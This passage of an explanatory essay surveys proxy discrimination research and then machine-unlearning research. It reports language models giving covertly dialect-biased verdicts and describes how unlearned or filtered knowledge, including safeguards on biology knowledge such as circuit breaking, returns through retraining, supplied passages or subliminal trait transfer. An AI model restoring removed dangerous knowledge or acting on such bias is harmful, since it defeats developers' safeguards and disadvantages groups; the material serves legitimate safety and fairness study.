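Weerts and colleagues call the two conditions *proxy capacity* and *proxy use*, following Tschantz. They also distinguish a *simple proxy*, which is a single variable, from a *complex proxy*, which is a set of variables that reveal the attribute only when combined.

Even a simple proxy can be hard to detect from summary statistics. In the 1994 census data that Zhao and Gordon also used, one column gives each person's relationship to the householder. It lists 19,715 men and one woman as husbands, and 2,328 women and three men as wives. Yet on a scale where 1 means two variables are interchangeable, relationship scores only 0.271 as a proxy for sex, because categories such as "not in family" contain many people of both sexes.

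Weerts and colleagues illustrate a complex proxy with a hypothetical school that once admitted only boys and later became co-educational. Neither attendance nor age alone reveals an applicant's sex, but everyone who attended the school and is above a certain age is a man. Location data could supply many such combinations. Some advertising systems can locate a phone to the nearest metre, which is enough to tell the men's bathroom from the women's.

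An auditor can look for complex proxies by training a model to predict the attribute from sets of features. But there are so many possible combinations that some will match the attribute by chance. In the census data, everyone born in Laos is recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but there are only 23 of them.

Complex proxies also make it harder to test whether a model uses a protected attribute. An auditor can check whether a hiring model marks down CVs that contain the word "women's" by deleting the word and running the model again, but to check whether a model uses skin colour in photographs, the auditor would need photographs that differ only in skin colour.

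### Race in medical images

Medical scans are an extreme case of complex proxies, since each consists of thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from such images, although radiologists widely believed that nobody could tell race from them. They also tested the networks on data from hospitals that had not supplied the training images. The networks' AUC, the probability of ranking a random member of a group above a random non-member (0.5 for guessing), was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

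Gichoya and colleagues then searched for the proxy and could not find it, so a hospital that wanted its software to be blind to race would have nothing obvious to remove. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. Networks could still identify race after the researchers had filtered the images until no anatomy was visible, and in most cases one ninth of an X-ray worked almost as well as the whole.

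The result may not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from other institutions, but could not reliably predict race. Their limited success with race seemed to come from predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups. For X-rays, *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for finding such signals, moderately supports the finding by Gichoya and colleagues. Among patients with the same diagnosis in one large dataset, an average of 3.3 out of ten detection methods still found race in the models' internal features. This average excludes three further methods that gave a positive result every time.

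A model can infer race from an image, but a model trained to find disease may not use race to do so. Gichoya and colleagues found that they could train a new final layer to predict race from a disease model's internal features. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains why this doesn't prove that the disease model uses race. For example, blue and orange crosses and circles can be plotted by two measurements so that one diagonal line separates the colours and the other separates the shapes. A model that sorts by colour needs both measurements, which are also enough to sort by shape, but shape doesn't affect how it sorts by colour. Similarly, a disease model's features may contain information about race that its final layer doesn't use.

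Glocker and colleagues also found that part of the difference in error rates between racial groups came from the test data. In one of their two X-ray collections, 41% of the scans of white patients showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 33% of the scans of black patients, and the groups also differed in age. When the researchers resampled the test data to correct for such differences, the gaps shrank but did not disappear.

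Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, came closer to showing that models use the attributes they encode. They trained thousands of models on chest X-rays and compared how strongly each model's features encoded an attribute with how unequal its errors were across groups. For models that predict whether a patient is free of disease, the relevant error is labelling a sick person healthy. The better the features predicted age, the larger the gap in this error between old and young patients. The correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined. These are correlations across models, so something else about a model could produce both the encoding and the gap.

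*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* addresses much of this problem with an experiment that varied how strongly a model's features encoded race. The researchers trained 125 versions of the model, which detects enlarged hearts, and found that fairness depended on the strength of the encoding, with a correlation of 0.469. This is fairly good evidence that some disease models use race, at least for this condition. Some versions were fairer than the original and still performed well.

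### Dialect

Dialect is also a proxy made up of many small features of grammar and spelling, but researchers can vary it without changing a text's meaning. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) took 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. They put each text into a prompt about its writer and measured which words the language model was likely to produce next. They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and the prompts never mentioned race. They got similar results with unpaired tweets, which are more realistic because people who speak different dialects often write about different things.

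In one experiment, models had to convict or acquit a defendant when the only evidence was a text the defendant had written. They convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and in 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt specified that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs.

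Because the paired texts differ only in dialect, the experiment shows directly that dialect influences the models' responses. The evidence linking the dialect to race comes from outside the models, since people who read or hear it identify its speakers as black more often than chance. Hofmann and colleagues did not test whether the models infer the speaker's race as a separate step, so the models may simply associate the dialect with bad traits. However, those traits closely resemble the stereotypes about African Americans that white Americans and others reported to psychologists in the 1930s, and a general bias against dialects or messy spelling could not adequately explain the results.

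The same models gave much more favourable answers when the researchers asked about African Americans by name. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, was far more positive about them than its predecessor GPT-3, but its associations with the dialect had not clearly improved. The feedback was a kind of fairness through unawareness for language models, because it changed what the model said about a named group without clearly changing how it responded to the proxy.

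The trials are artificial, and all 12 models are now old. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models with downloadable weights on sentences attributed to a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate. Negative adjectives were on average about 17% more probable after African American English than after the same content in standard English. They were about 13% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin but less probable after standard Nigerian English, so the models did not penalise every sign that a speaker was Nigerian.

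These dialect effects are small, only modestly larger than those Abdullah and Orji found when they ran the same test with trivial differences, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Part of the effect may also come from unfamiliarity rather than prejudice, since Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more probable for a roommate, which is hard to explain as a stereotype. The study measured word probabilities, not housing decisions, so it is weaker evidence of harm than the trials, though it covers newer models.

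Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that dialect bias grows when a model compares two texts directly, so tests of one text at a time may underestimate it. A model that ranks applicants against each other could therefore show more bias than one that scores them separately. Telling the model which dialect it was reading also made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues got favourable answers when they named the racial group.

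### Names and conversation topics

Names are the most familiar proxy for ethnicity. American researchers who lack data on race often estimate it with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines the racial make-up of people with the same surname in the census with that of the place where the person lives. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared BISG with language models that were given a name and a place and asked to pick a category. The test used 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina who had stated their race when they registered.

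The best result was 84.7% accuracy, against 68.2% for BISG. In the main comparison for Florida, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right 83.8% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 76.0% when it was given only surname and county, so half of its lead over BISG came from first names, which BISG does not use. The lead was largest for black voters, of whom Gemini correctly identified 81.7% and BISG 48.8%.

The comparison put BISG at some disadvantage because it used the voter's county, although BISG can work with much smaller areas, and because the samples contained equal numbers from four racial groups, although BISG does best on white people. On a sample of local officials that was about 65% white, BISG scored 84.5% and Gemini 90.4%. Still, a user no longer needs census tables or training data to guess ethnicity from a name, and the approach also works to some extent in countries without such tables.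 Gemini identified the correct religious sect, out of seven, from Lebanese names 64.3% of the time.

Dasanaike's results concern only inference, because the models were prompted to guess people's ethnicity and made no decisions about them. Testing whether a model that reads job applications treats people differently because of their names requires changing the name on an application and checking whether the recommendation changes.

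A model can also produce group differences without being able to identify the groups. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took more than 34,000 real conversations between people and chatbots, added a question to each where the advice matters, such as what salary to ask for, and had three language models answer. The people had told the researchers their age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics, but rarely mentioned them in the conversations.

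Where salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged 342 dollars a year and never exceeded 883. Recommendations could differ by as much as 20,000 dollars between individual conversations. The topic of the earlier conversation was generally the best predictor of the answer. Recommendations were higher after people had talked about luxury travel and lower after they had talked about budgets or looking for a job. Younger users talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower recommendations.

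The models were poor at inferring users' characteristics. Kimi K2.6, a larger model, did better than always guessing the most common answer for only two of the seven characteristics tested, gender and English proficiency. Probes trained on the internal activations of two of the smaller models did only slightly better than guessing. So the study shows that, as in the postcode case, a weight on a correlate of the protected attributes is enough to affect the output, without accurate inference of the attributes.

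The role of topic is less certain than the role of dialect, because the researchers estimated it by regression and did not assign topics to people. Topic also explained only part of the group differences: adding it to the regression reduced the estimated influence of the demographic characteristics by about 15%. Instructing the models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with political questions, which is roughly what we'd expect if the models were responding to the topic and not to the user's age or gender.

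### Predictors with a reason of their own

Talking about a job search is a poor reason to recommend a lower salary. A credit score is a much better reason to refuse a loan, because it summarises how the applicant has handled earlier debts. But credit scores in the United States correlate with race, and people disagree about whether a lender that relies on them is discriminating by proxy.

Prince and Schwarcz argue that whether a lender can justify using the score depends on where the score gets its predictive power. In the linear model, this means the lender could justify $b$, the part of the score's coefficient that remains when race is in the regression, but not the proxy effect $c\delta$. The score can therefore be both a legitimate predictor and a proxy.

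Under this view, a model can disadvantage a protected group without counting as proxy discrimination. In an example from Weerts and colleagues, a hiring program rewards a rich vocabulary as a sign of education, and so favours unbelievers if education tends to weaken religious belief. As with race and the life insurer's Facebook group, Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination.

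Critics of credit scores can also object to $b$ itself. Somebody who could only borrow at a high interest rate because of where they lived or who they were is more likely to have missed a payment. The missed payment is real and predicts further ones, but it is partly a result of earlier discrimination. No regression on the lender's data can separate that part out, because the data don't include the reason for the missed payment. The disagreement is then about how much responsibility a lender bears for other people's injustices, and better statistics won't settle it.

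Datta and colleagues cite an easier case, *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which an American employer required a high-school diploma for jobs where a diploma had little to do with competence. The requirement excluded black workers and had no good justification.

### The legal position

Besides disparate treatment, American law recognises disparate impact, which covers neutral practices that disadvantage a group without sufficient justification. Most proxy effects in machine learning can only fall under disparate impact, which the federal government has largely stopped pursuing. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from Regulation B, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. However, an executive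 order cannot repeal a statute, and employees can still sue over disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts et al., 2023) explains that four main European Union directives prohibit both direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact and can be justified. Direct discrimination requires no intent, generally cannot be justified, and extends to criteria that are "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. The EU's Court of Justice has held that pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex, but that country of birth is not inextricably linked to ethnic origin. The paper concludes from such cases that the link has to be close to deterministic and that the criterion must have significantly influenced the outcome. Using a postcode would therefore usually count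 as indirect discrimination at most, while using a complex proxy like the boys' school might count as direct.

### Blindness and its alternatives

Leaving the attribute out can be reasonable even though proxies remain. Anybody can check whether a model has a column for race, whereas checking for proxy use takes data, access and judgement. The lender also need not collect sensitive information that it might leak or misuse. Leaving the attribute out also removes part of the effect, as it did for the motor insurer, and it works quite well where the remaining features are poor proxies.

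Withholding a protected attribute works badly when the inputs are rich, as with X-rays or free text, and the case for using the attribute is then stronger. Developers can use it in training to correct a model that then runs without it, and auditors need it, or an estimate of it, to measure how the model affects each group. Yang and colleagues report a model for detecting enlarged hearts whose rate of missed cases differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 and over. Training methods that used the age labels closed the gap while keeping overall accuracy about the same. Across the study's tasks, though, making models fairer this way sometimes worsened other measures, including how well the predicted probabilities matched the true rates in each group.

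The corrections also did not reliably work at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the models on X-rays from those hospitals for 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute. In five of them, the models that were fairer on the original data were less fair on the new data, and in three more, fairness on the original data was only weakly related to fairness on the new data. The models that stayed fair were often those whose features encoded the least demographic information. To identify those models, a hospital must test how well their features predict race, sex or age, so it still needs to have recorded these attributes.

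## How unlearned knowledge returns

A lender can delete the race column before training a model. But a language model has usually learned a fact long before anyone asks its developer to remove it, and the developer can't identify the weights that store it. Developers usually train the model a little more, with an objective that penalises it for producing the fact. The fact can then return as residue, because the extra training only suppressed it, or as reconstruction, because the model can infer it from other knowledge the developer left in place.

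### What the methods change

A language model predicts text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its *loss* on a text is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Ordinary training lowers this loss. *Gradient ascent*, the simplest unlearning method, raises it on the forget set. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set, so that the model minimises

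$$-L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retained material.

The first term has no lower limit, since the model can always make the forgotten text less probable still, and Wang and colleagues note that gradient ascent risks damaging knowledge that should stay. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) borrows its form from methods that train models on people's preferences between answers, and treats the forget set as answers to avoid. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives a forgotten text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises

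$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right).$$

At first this method's updates are as strong as those of gradient ascent, but they weaken as $r$ approaches zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, they are about two thirds as strong as at first once the text is a thousand times less probable than before.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on activations instead of output probabilities. At chosen layers, it pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random direction and keeps those for retain-set text close to their original values. Other methods leave the weights alone and intervene while the model runs, for example by corrupting the input. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, points out that these methods may hide an output while leaving the underlying representation intact.

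None of these objectives measures whether the knowledge is still in the weights. Gradient ascent and NPO reward any change that makes certain sentences improbable. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested the best result that training on outputs could achieve. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the *oracle*, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

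Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had now unlearned Korean perfectly. But when Lee and colleagues trained it and the oracle on Korean text, it learned the language much faster. A third model, which had started from random weights and learned to copy the same predictions, was about as slow as the oracle. An experiment in which the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction showed the same pattern. Since the models' outputs matched before retraining, the difference in speed must have come from their weights.

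RMU changes the model more deeply, but it may still leave the unwanted knowledge in place. In a comment on the team's forum post about *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one reader guessed that an RMU model detects the unwanted topic, adds a large disturbance to its activations, and otherwise computes as before. The guess was untested, but if it is right, disabling either the detection or the disturbance would bring the knowledge back.

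### Further training on harmless text

Training an unlearned model on loosely related text is often enough to bring back what it had unlearned. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a model memorise an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then unlearn it. Given the first half of an 80-word passage, the unlearned model no longer continued in Rowling's words. Hu and colleagues then trained it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, written by GPT-4, with no text from the excerpt. After this training, the model reproduced much more of the original wording, sometimes verbatim. It could not have learned Rowling's sentences from facts about her characters, so the wording must have remained in the model after unlearning.

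In a smaller experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark". They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". "Mark" became more probable again, although the retraining lists never included it. After the longest of three retraining runs, the model produced the pair in every test if the original data had contained it seven times, in 23% of tests if three times, and in none if once. Unlearning had made each name improbable given the names before it, but had not removed the association between "Anthony" and "Mark".

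Hu and colleagues concluded that retraining works better the more closely its text relates to the forgotten material. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, lists of women's names 20% of the time, and gibberish 9%. On BLUR, a later benchmark by some of the same researchers, text on the same topic also restored the most.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) disputes this explanation. BLUR's sets of retraining text differed in size, so one pass through a larger set gave the model more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during retraining, so the result depended on when the researchers measured it. When every set provided the same number of updates and each run was judged by its best score, the advantage of on-topic text largely disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even the filler text *Lorem ipsum* restored about as much knowledge as text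 about Harry Potter.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues propose that similar sentence structure matters more than a similar topic. They measure it by counting the single-character edits $d(s_1,s_2)$ needed to turn one sentence into another:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}.$$

They tested this on TOFU's invented authors. The model had to forget the full names of ten authors, which it had learned as answers to questions such as who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One retraining set asked other questions about the same people, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions. The second set's average similarity to the forgotten questions and answers was 0.45, compared with 0.23 for the first.

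The first set contains both Basil's name and his birthplace, which nearly reveal the answer. Yet after thorough unlearning by gradient ascent, it restored nothing, while the questions about strangers soon brought the forgotten names back. A Taiwanese author's name carries no information about a Kuwaiti one, so the recovered names are also residue left in the model.

The names returned because unlearning had mostly suppressed the words that came before them. Every answer in the forget set used a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that unlearning raised the model's loss much more on the stock phrases than on the names. Once retraining restored the stock phrase, the model produced the name as well.

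This suggests an easy improvement, paraphrasing the forget set so that no one phrase can absorb most of the unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning with paraphrases from GPT-4o, the names did not return at any stage of retraining the researchers checked. The model also kept more of what it should have, with its average score on the retained authors rising from 0.16 to 0.31. That score is still low, and the fact that this kind of retraining didn't bring the names back doesn't prove that they are gone.

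The evidence that structure matters is strong on TOFU, whose questions are unusually uniform, but weaker elsewhere. In BLUR's Harry Potter test, all three sets of retraining text have similarity scores between 0.177 and 0.189. Their effects are also similar, which is consistent with structure mattering but also with it hardly mattering.

### When some forgotten facts restore others

Text about the same people might help a model to guess a missing fact, which would make its return partly reconstruction. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to exclude this. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true answer and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

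$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0,$$

which means that, apart from chance variation in training, the weights would be the same if the true answer had been the other year.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger look for signs that it isn't zero. They choose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. If the model can answer these again, it must have kept them through the unlearning, because the retraining couldn't have taught them.

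The held-out facts mostly came back after retraining. Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with training on retained text, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They used three sets of facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, and counted only unlearning that lowered the model's accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. After retraining, the unlearned models scored at least 88% as high on the held-out facts as the original model did after the same retraining. The facts often came back even after much harsher unlearning.

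The 88% needs some adjustment because the questions were multiple-choice. Guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so even a model with no residual knowledge would score well above zero on this measure.

The results were different for the cleanest set of facts, which paired random names with random birth years and so were certainly independent. A model that had never seen these facts scored at most 31.2% on the held-out years after retraining on the others. When Deeb and Roger taught the model the birth years and then unlearned them, RMU still left most of them recoverable. With the other two methods, the retrained models reached less than 35% of the original model's score, which is close to guessing.

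Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a brief extra round of training are stored less deeply and are easier to remove than facts from the original training. If so, benchmarks built on invented facts, such as TOFU, may make unlearning methods look more effective than they are. Even so, the forgotten names in the TOFU experiments came back.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that this test could miss leftover knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because uncovering some facts would then not uncover the others. They did test a model trained to stop giving certain birth years while still giving others. They knew the information was still there because they had taught the model the years using only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some using only the second half. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the chosen years to 35%, and retraining brought it back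 to 83%.

Image classifiers can recover unlearned knowledge even when the retraining includes no forgotten examples. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made classifiers unlearn 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes. Several methods reduced accuracy on those photographs to around 50%, roughly what a classifier achieves if it never saw them. The researchers then trained the unlearned classifiers on only the retain set, the training data they had not been made to forget, and accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose to nearly 100%. A classifier that had never seen the photographs stayed at about 50% after the same training, so the unlearned classifiers could not have learned the answers from the retained images.

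That 50% reflects a mild form of reconstruction. A classifier that never saw the odd aeroplanes still recognises about half of them, because it has learned from other aeroplanes. It recognises nearly all of the typical aeroplanes it never saw. Removing an example may therefore have little effect if the rest of the data resemble it, though this would not count as a failure of unlearning.

### Deduction from retained facts

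Family relationships make the same problem easy to see in language models. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* uses a fictional family in which Camila Flores is married to Xavier Ross and has a child, Wyatt. Suppose a model knows four facts:

1. Camila's child is Wyatt.
2. Wyatt's mother is Camila.
3. Camila's husband is Xavier.
4. Wyatt's father is Xavier.

The developer wants to remove fact 1. Suppose there are two rules: anyone whose mother is Camila is her child, and so is anyone whose father is her husband. (The second rule ignores the possibility that Camila is a stepmother.) If the model loses only fact 1, it can reconstruct it from fact 2, as in the Weasley example. If it loses facts 1 and 2, it can reconstruct fact 1 from facts 3 and 4. The developer must therefore remove fact 1, fact 2 and either fact 3 or fact 4.

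The benchmark calls $\{1,2,3\}$ and $\{1,2,4\}$ *minimal deep unlearning sets*, because each prevents the deduction and no smaller part of it would. If $U$ is what a method actually removed and $U^*$ is a minimal set, the method's *recall* is the largest value of

$$\frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

over all the minimal sets. *Accuracy* is the share of the facts outside the best-matching set that the model still knows. A method that removes only facts 1 and 2 has a recall of two thirds, which sounds like partial success, but anyone can still work out who Camila's child is. In fact, any recall below 1 leaves the target deducible, because a method that blocked every deduction would have removed at least one minimal set completely.

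The full benchmark contains 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictional people, along with 48 rules that connect the relationships. The researchers taught these facts to four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, then used four unlearning methods to remove one relationship at a time. Removing a single fact deeply could require removing more than ten facts.

No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B did best, with an average recall of 0.75 when it kept at least 80% of the other facts. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little damage, so the hard part was finding and removing the right supporting facts. Unlearning also damaged facts about other family relationships more than biographical facts, presumably because the family facts are more like the target.

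Three of the four unlearning methods did better on the larger models, and the researchers suggest that larger models have a better grasp of how the facts connect. The benchmark checks which facts remain and uses a set of rules to deduce others from them. It doesn't measure how well each model can reason from the remaining facts, so the result doesn't mean that larger models are worse at reconstruction.

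Few real facts follow from one another by fixed rules, as family relations do. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) argues that such rules miss the probabilistic links between facts, and discusses the case of unlearning who runs a company. The person who signs the annual letter to shareholders is probably the chief executive, but not certainly. The paper therefore uses a strong language model as an adversary that tries to infer the forgotten fact. With such links, there may be no clear point at which a developer has removed enough.

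Wang and colleagues point out that unlearning a fact is a different problem from editing one. A developer who changes who Wyatt's father is can trace the consequences forwards from the change, but to unlearn the fact, the developer has to search backwards for everything that might lead to it.

### Hints scattered through the training data

A model can also make the inference during training. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained a language model on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, without the distances in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning. In other experiments, models trained on individual coin tosses could report whether the coin was biased.

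This is reconstruction from proxies, since each distance is a harmless fact that narrows the possibilities a little, like the hundred habits that are weak evidence individually but together reveal an applicant's group. It is a particular problem for a developer who removes every sentence that states a fact and then trains a new model on the rest. The effect was unreliable, though, especially when smaller models had to infer complicated patterns, so a model won't necessarily combine the hints even when there are enough of them.

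### Traits carried by unrelated data

A person with a map could have made the same inference as the model in the Paris experiment, but in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) describe a case where a person reading the training data would find no sign of the trait it passes on. They gave a *teacher* model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a *student* model on the rest. The student also came to like owls. The same happened when the teacher generated computer code or written reasoning, but not when the teacher and student were built from different base models.

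The need for a shared base model has a mathematical explanation. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta$ in them. Let $J$ describe how the outputs on some set of inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs on those inputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The component of this movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

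$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

To this approximation, imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. It moves the student towards that change unless the teacher's outputs on those inputs stayed the same. The argument no longer applies if the student starts with different weights from the teacher, because its outputs then respond differently to changes in its weights. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind for small training steps.

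This counts as reconstruction for the student, because it never had the trait. The numbers are a proxy that only a network with nearly the same starting weights can use, which makes this an extreme example of usable information. The student doesn't infer the trait from what the numbers mean. The worry for unlearning is that a developer might remove something from a model, then bring it back by training the model on text from an older copy that still has it. The main experiments concern preferences and other behaviour, so they don't show that a specific fact, such as an author's birthplace, would return this way.

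Facts can also leak from a teacher in a more ordinary way, when the student learns from the teacher's full list of predictions rather than from finished text. A member of Lee's team gave an example in the forum discussion. Suppose a company has data centres in two towns, and a developer wants a new model to learn about only one of them. The developer deletes every sentence about the other but uses an old model, trained on unfiltered text, to supply the predictions. Given a permitted sentence that begins "The company's data centre is in", the old model assigns a high probability to both towns, so the student learns both. The team reported that combining filtered text with an unfiltered teacher had failed in a preliminary experiment with simple stories but worked better with languages.

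### Filtering the data before training

The most direct way to avoid residue is never to teach the model the barred information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. The filters targeted biological knowledge that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. A more selective filter passed those documents to a small classifier, which took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

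The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and much worse on the target questions. Further training on 300 million tokens about the target subject, over 10,000 steps, did not bring them up to the unfiltered model's level. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not change their knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles activations much as RMU does.

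This is the best evidence that any of these methods removes residue from a language model of useful size, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the models resisted retraining more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards. The longest option was correct for 46% of the original test questions, so the researchers removed questions that models could answer from the options alone and also scored each answer separately. Otherwise, a model that used the options as a proxy for the knowledge would have appeared to recover it.

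Filtering does less against reconstruction. A strict filter removes some proxies together with the target, because it discards whole documents. But the Paris experiment shows that a model may infer a fact from documents that each look harmless, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test for that. They did test putting the missing information in the prompt, and the filtered models answered well when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the passage, but no combination of defenses withstood both a passage and further training. Information in a prompt is neither residue nor reconstruction, because the user has supplied it again, but an AI agent that can search the web may retrieve it without the user's help.

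Adding false information was not a substitute for removing true information. When O'Brien and colleagues mixed rewritten, incorrect documents into the training data, the filtered models often did better on the target questions. They suspect that the documents helped the models guess by making them more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

### Distilling into a fresh model

Retraining a large model for every request is expensive, and so is labelling all its training data. Lee and colleagues therefore propose to unlearn first and then *distil*, which means training a new model to copy the unlearned model's predictions. Those predictions don't reveal the knowledge left in the unlearned model's weights, so a new model that starts from random weights should learn the behaviour without that knowledge.

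In experiments with Korean and arithmetic, distilled students relearned the missing skill much more slowly than models that had been unlearned but not distilled, and sometimes about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The students' random initialization matters, as it does in subliminal learning, where traits failed to pass between different base models. The quality of the unlearning also matters. RMU left the arithmetic model with 6.8% accuracy on the forbidden problems and only 62% on the permitted ones, and its student relearned faster than the others.

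A cheaper version, *UNDO*, starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model gives way to it, and $\beta$ scales it. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a filtered model with 60 to 80% of the computing power needed to retrain, and only 0.01% of the training data needed labels. But a commenter on the forum post found the results underwhelming, because even half of that resistance cost about 30% of full retraining. The team replied that developers often distil their models anyway, to make them cheaper to run, and in that case the extra cost is smaller.

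Distillation mostly stops residue, provided that the teacher doesn't reveal it, but it doesn't prevent deduction from retained facts. If the teacher retains the facts about who Camila's husband and Wyatt's father are, a good student will learn them too, and the rest can be deduced from them. The oracle in the Korean experiment also learned Korean, though slowly. Resistance to retraining therefore means that a model relearns a skill no faster than if it had never had it, not that it can never relearn it.

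### Moving the weights

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that would predict whether the forgotten aeroplanes came back. In most cases the methods that failed had barely moved the weights from their original values, while those that held up better had moved them further. One remedy is to make the distance part of the objective, so that the model minimises something like

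$$L_{\text{retain}} - \lambda\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the model moves away from them. An even simpler one adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set to repair the damage. Both resisted retraining much better than earlier methods. A method that other researchers had designed specifically to resist tampering added no protection in the same tests.

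The most resistant classifiers were also the least accurate on new images. Siddiqui and colleagues (revised January 2026) regard this as a basic tension that better methods may reduce. They tested only small image classifiers. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) later used a related idea, repeatedly blending a model's weights with random ones. After enough rounds, the weights would look like those of an untrained network.

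Distance between the weights before and after unlearning is a useful warning sign, but it can't prove that the knowledge was removed. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections can move the weights a long way without changing what the network computes. Siddiqui and colleagues' methods probably work because noise and retraining disrupt the old computation, not because of the distance itself.

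These methods address only the traces of forgotten material left in the model. Part of the repair is training on the retain set, so the model relearns whatever the retained data imply about that material.

### When the model has to work it out

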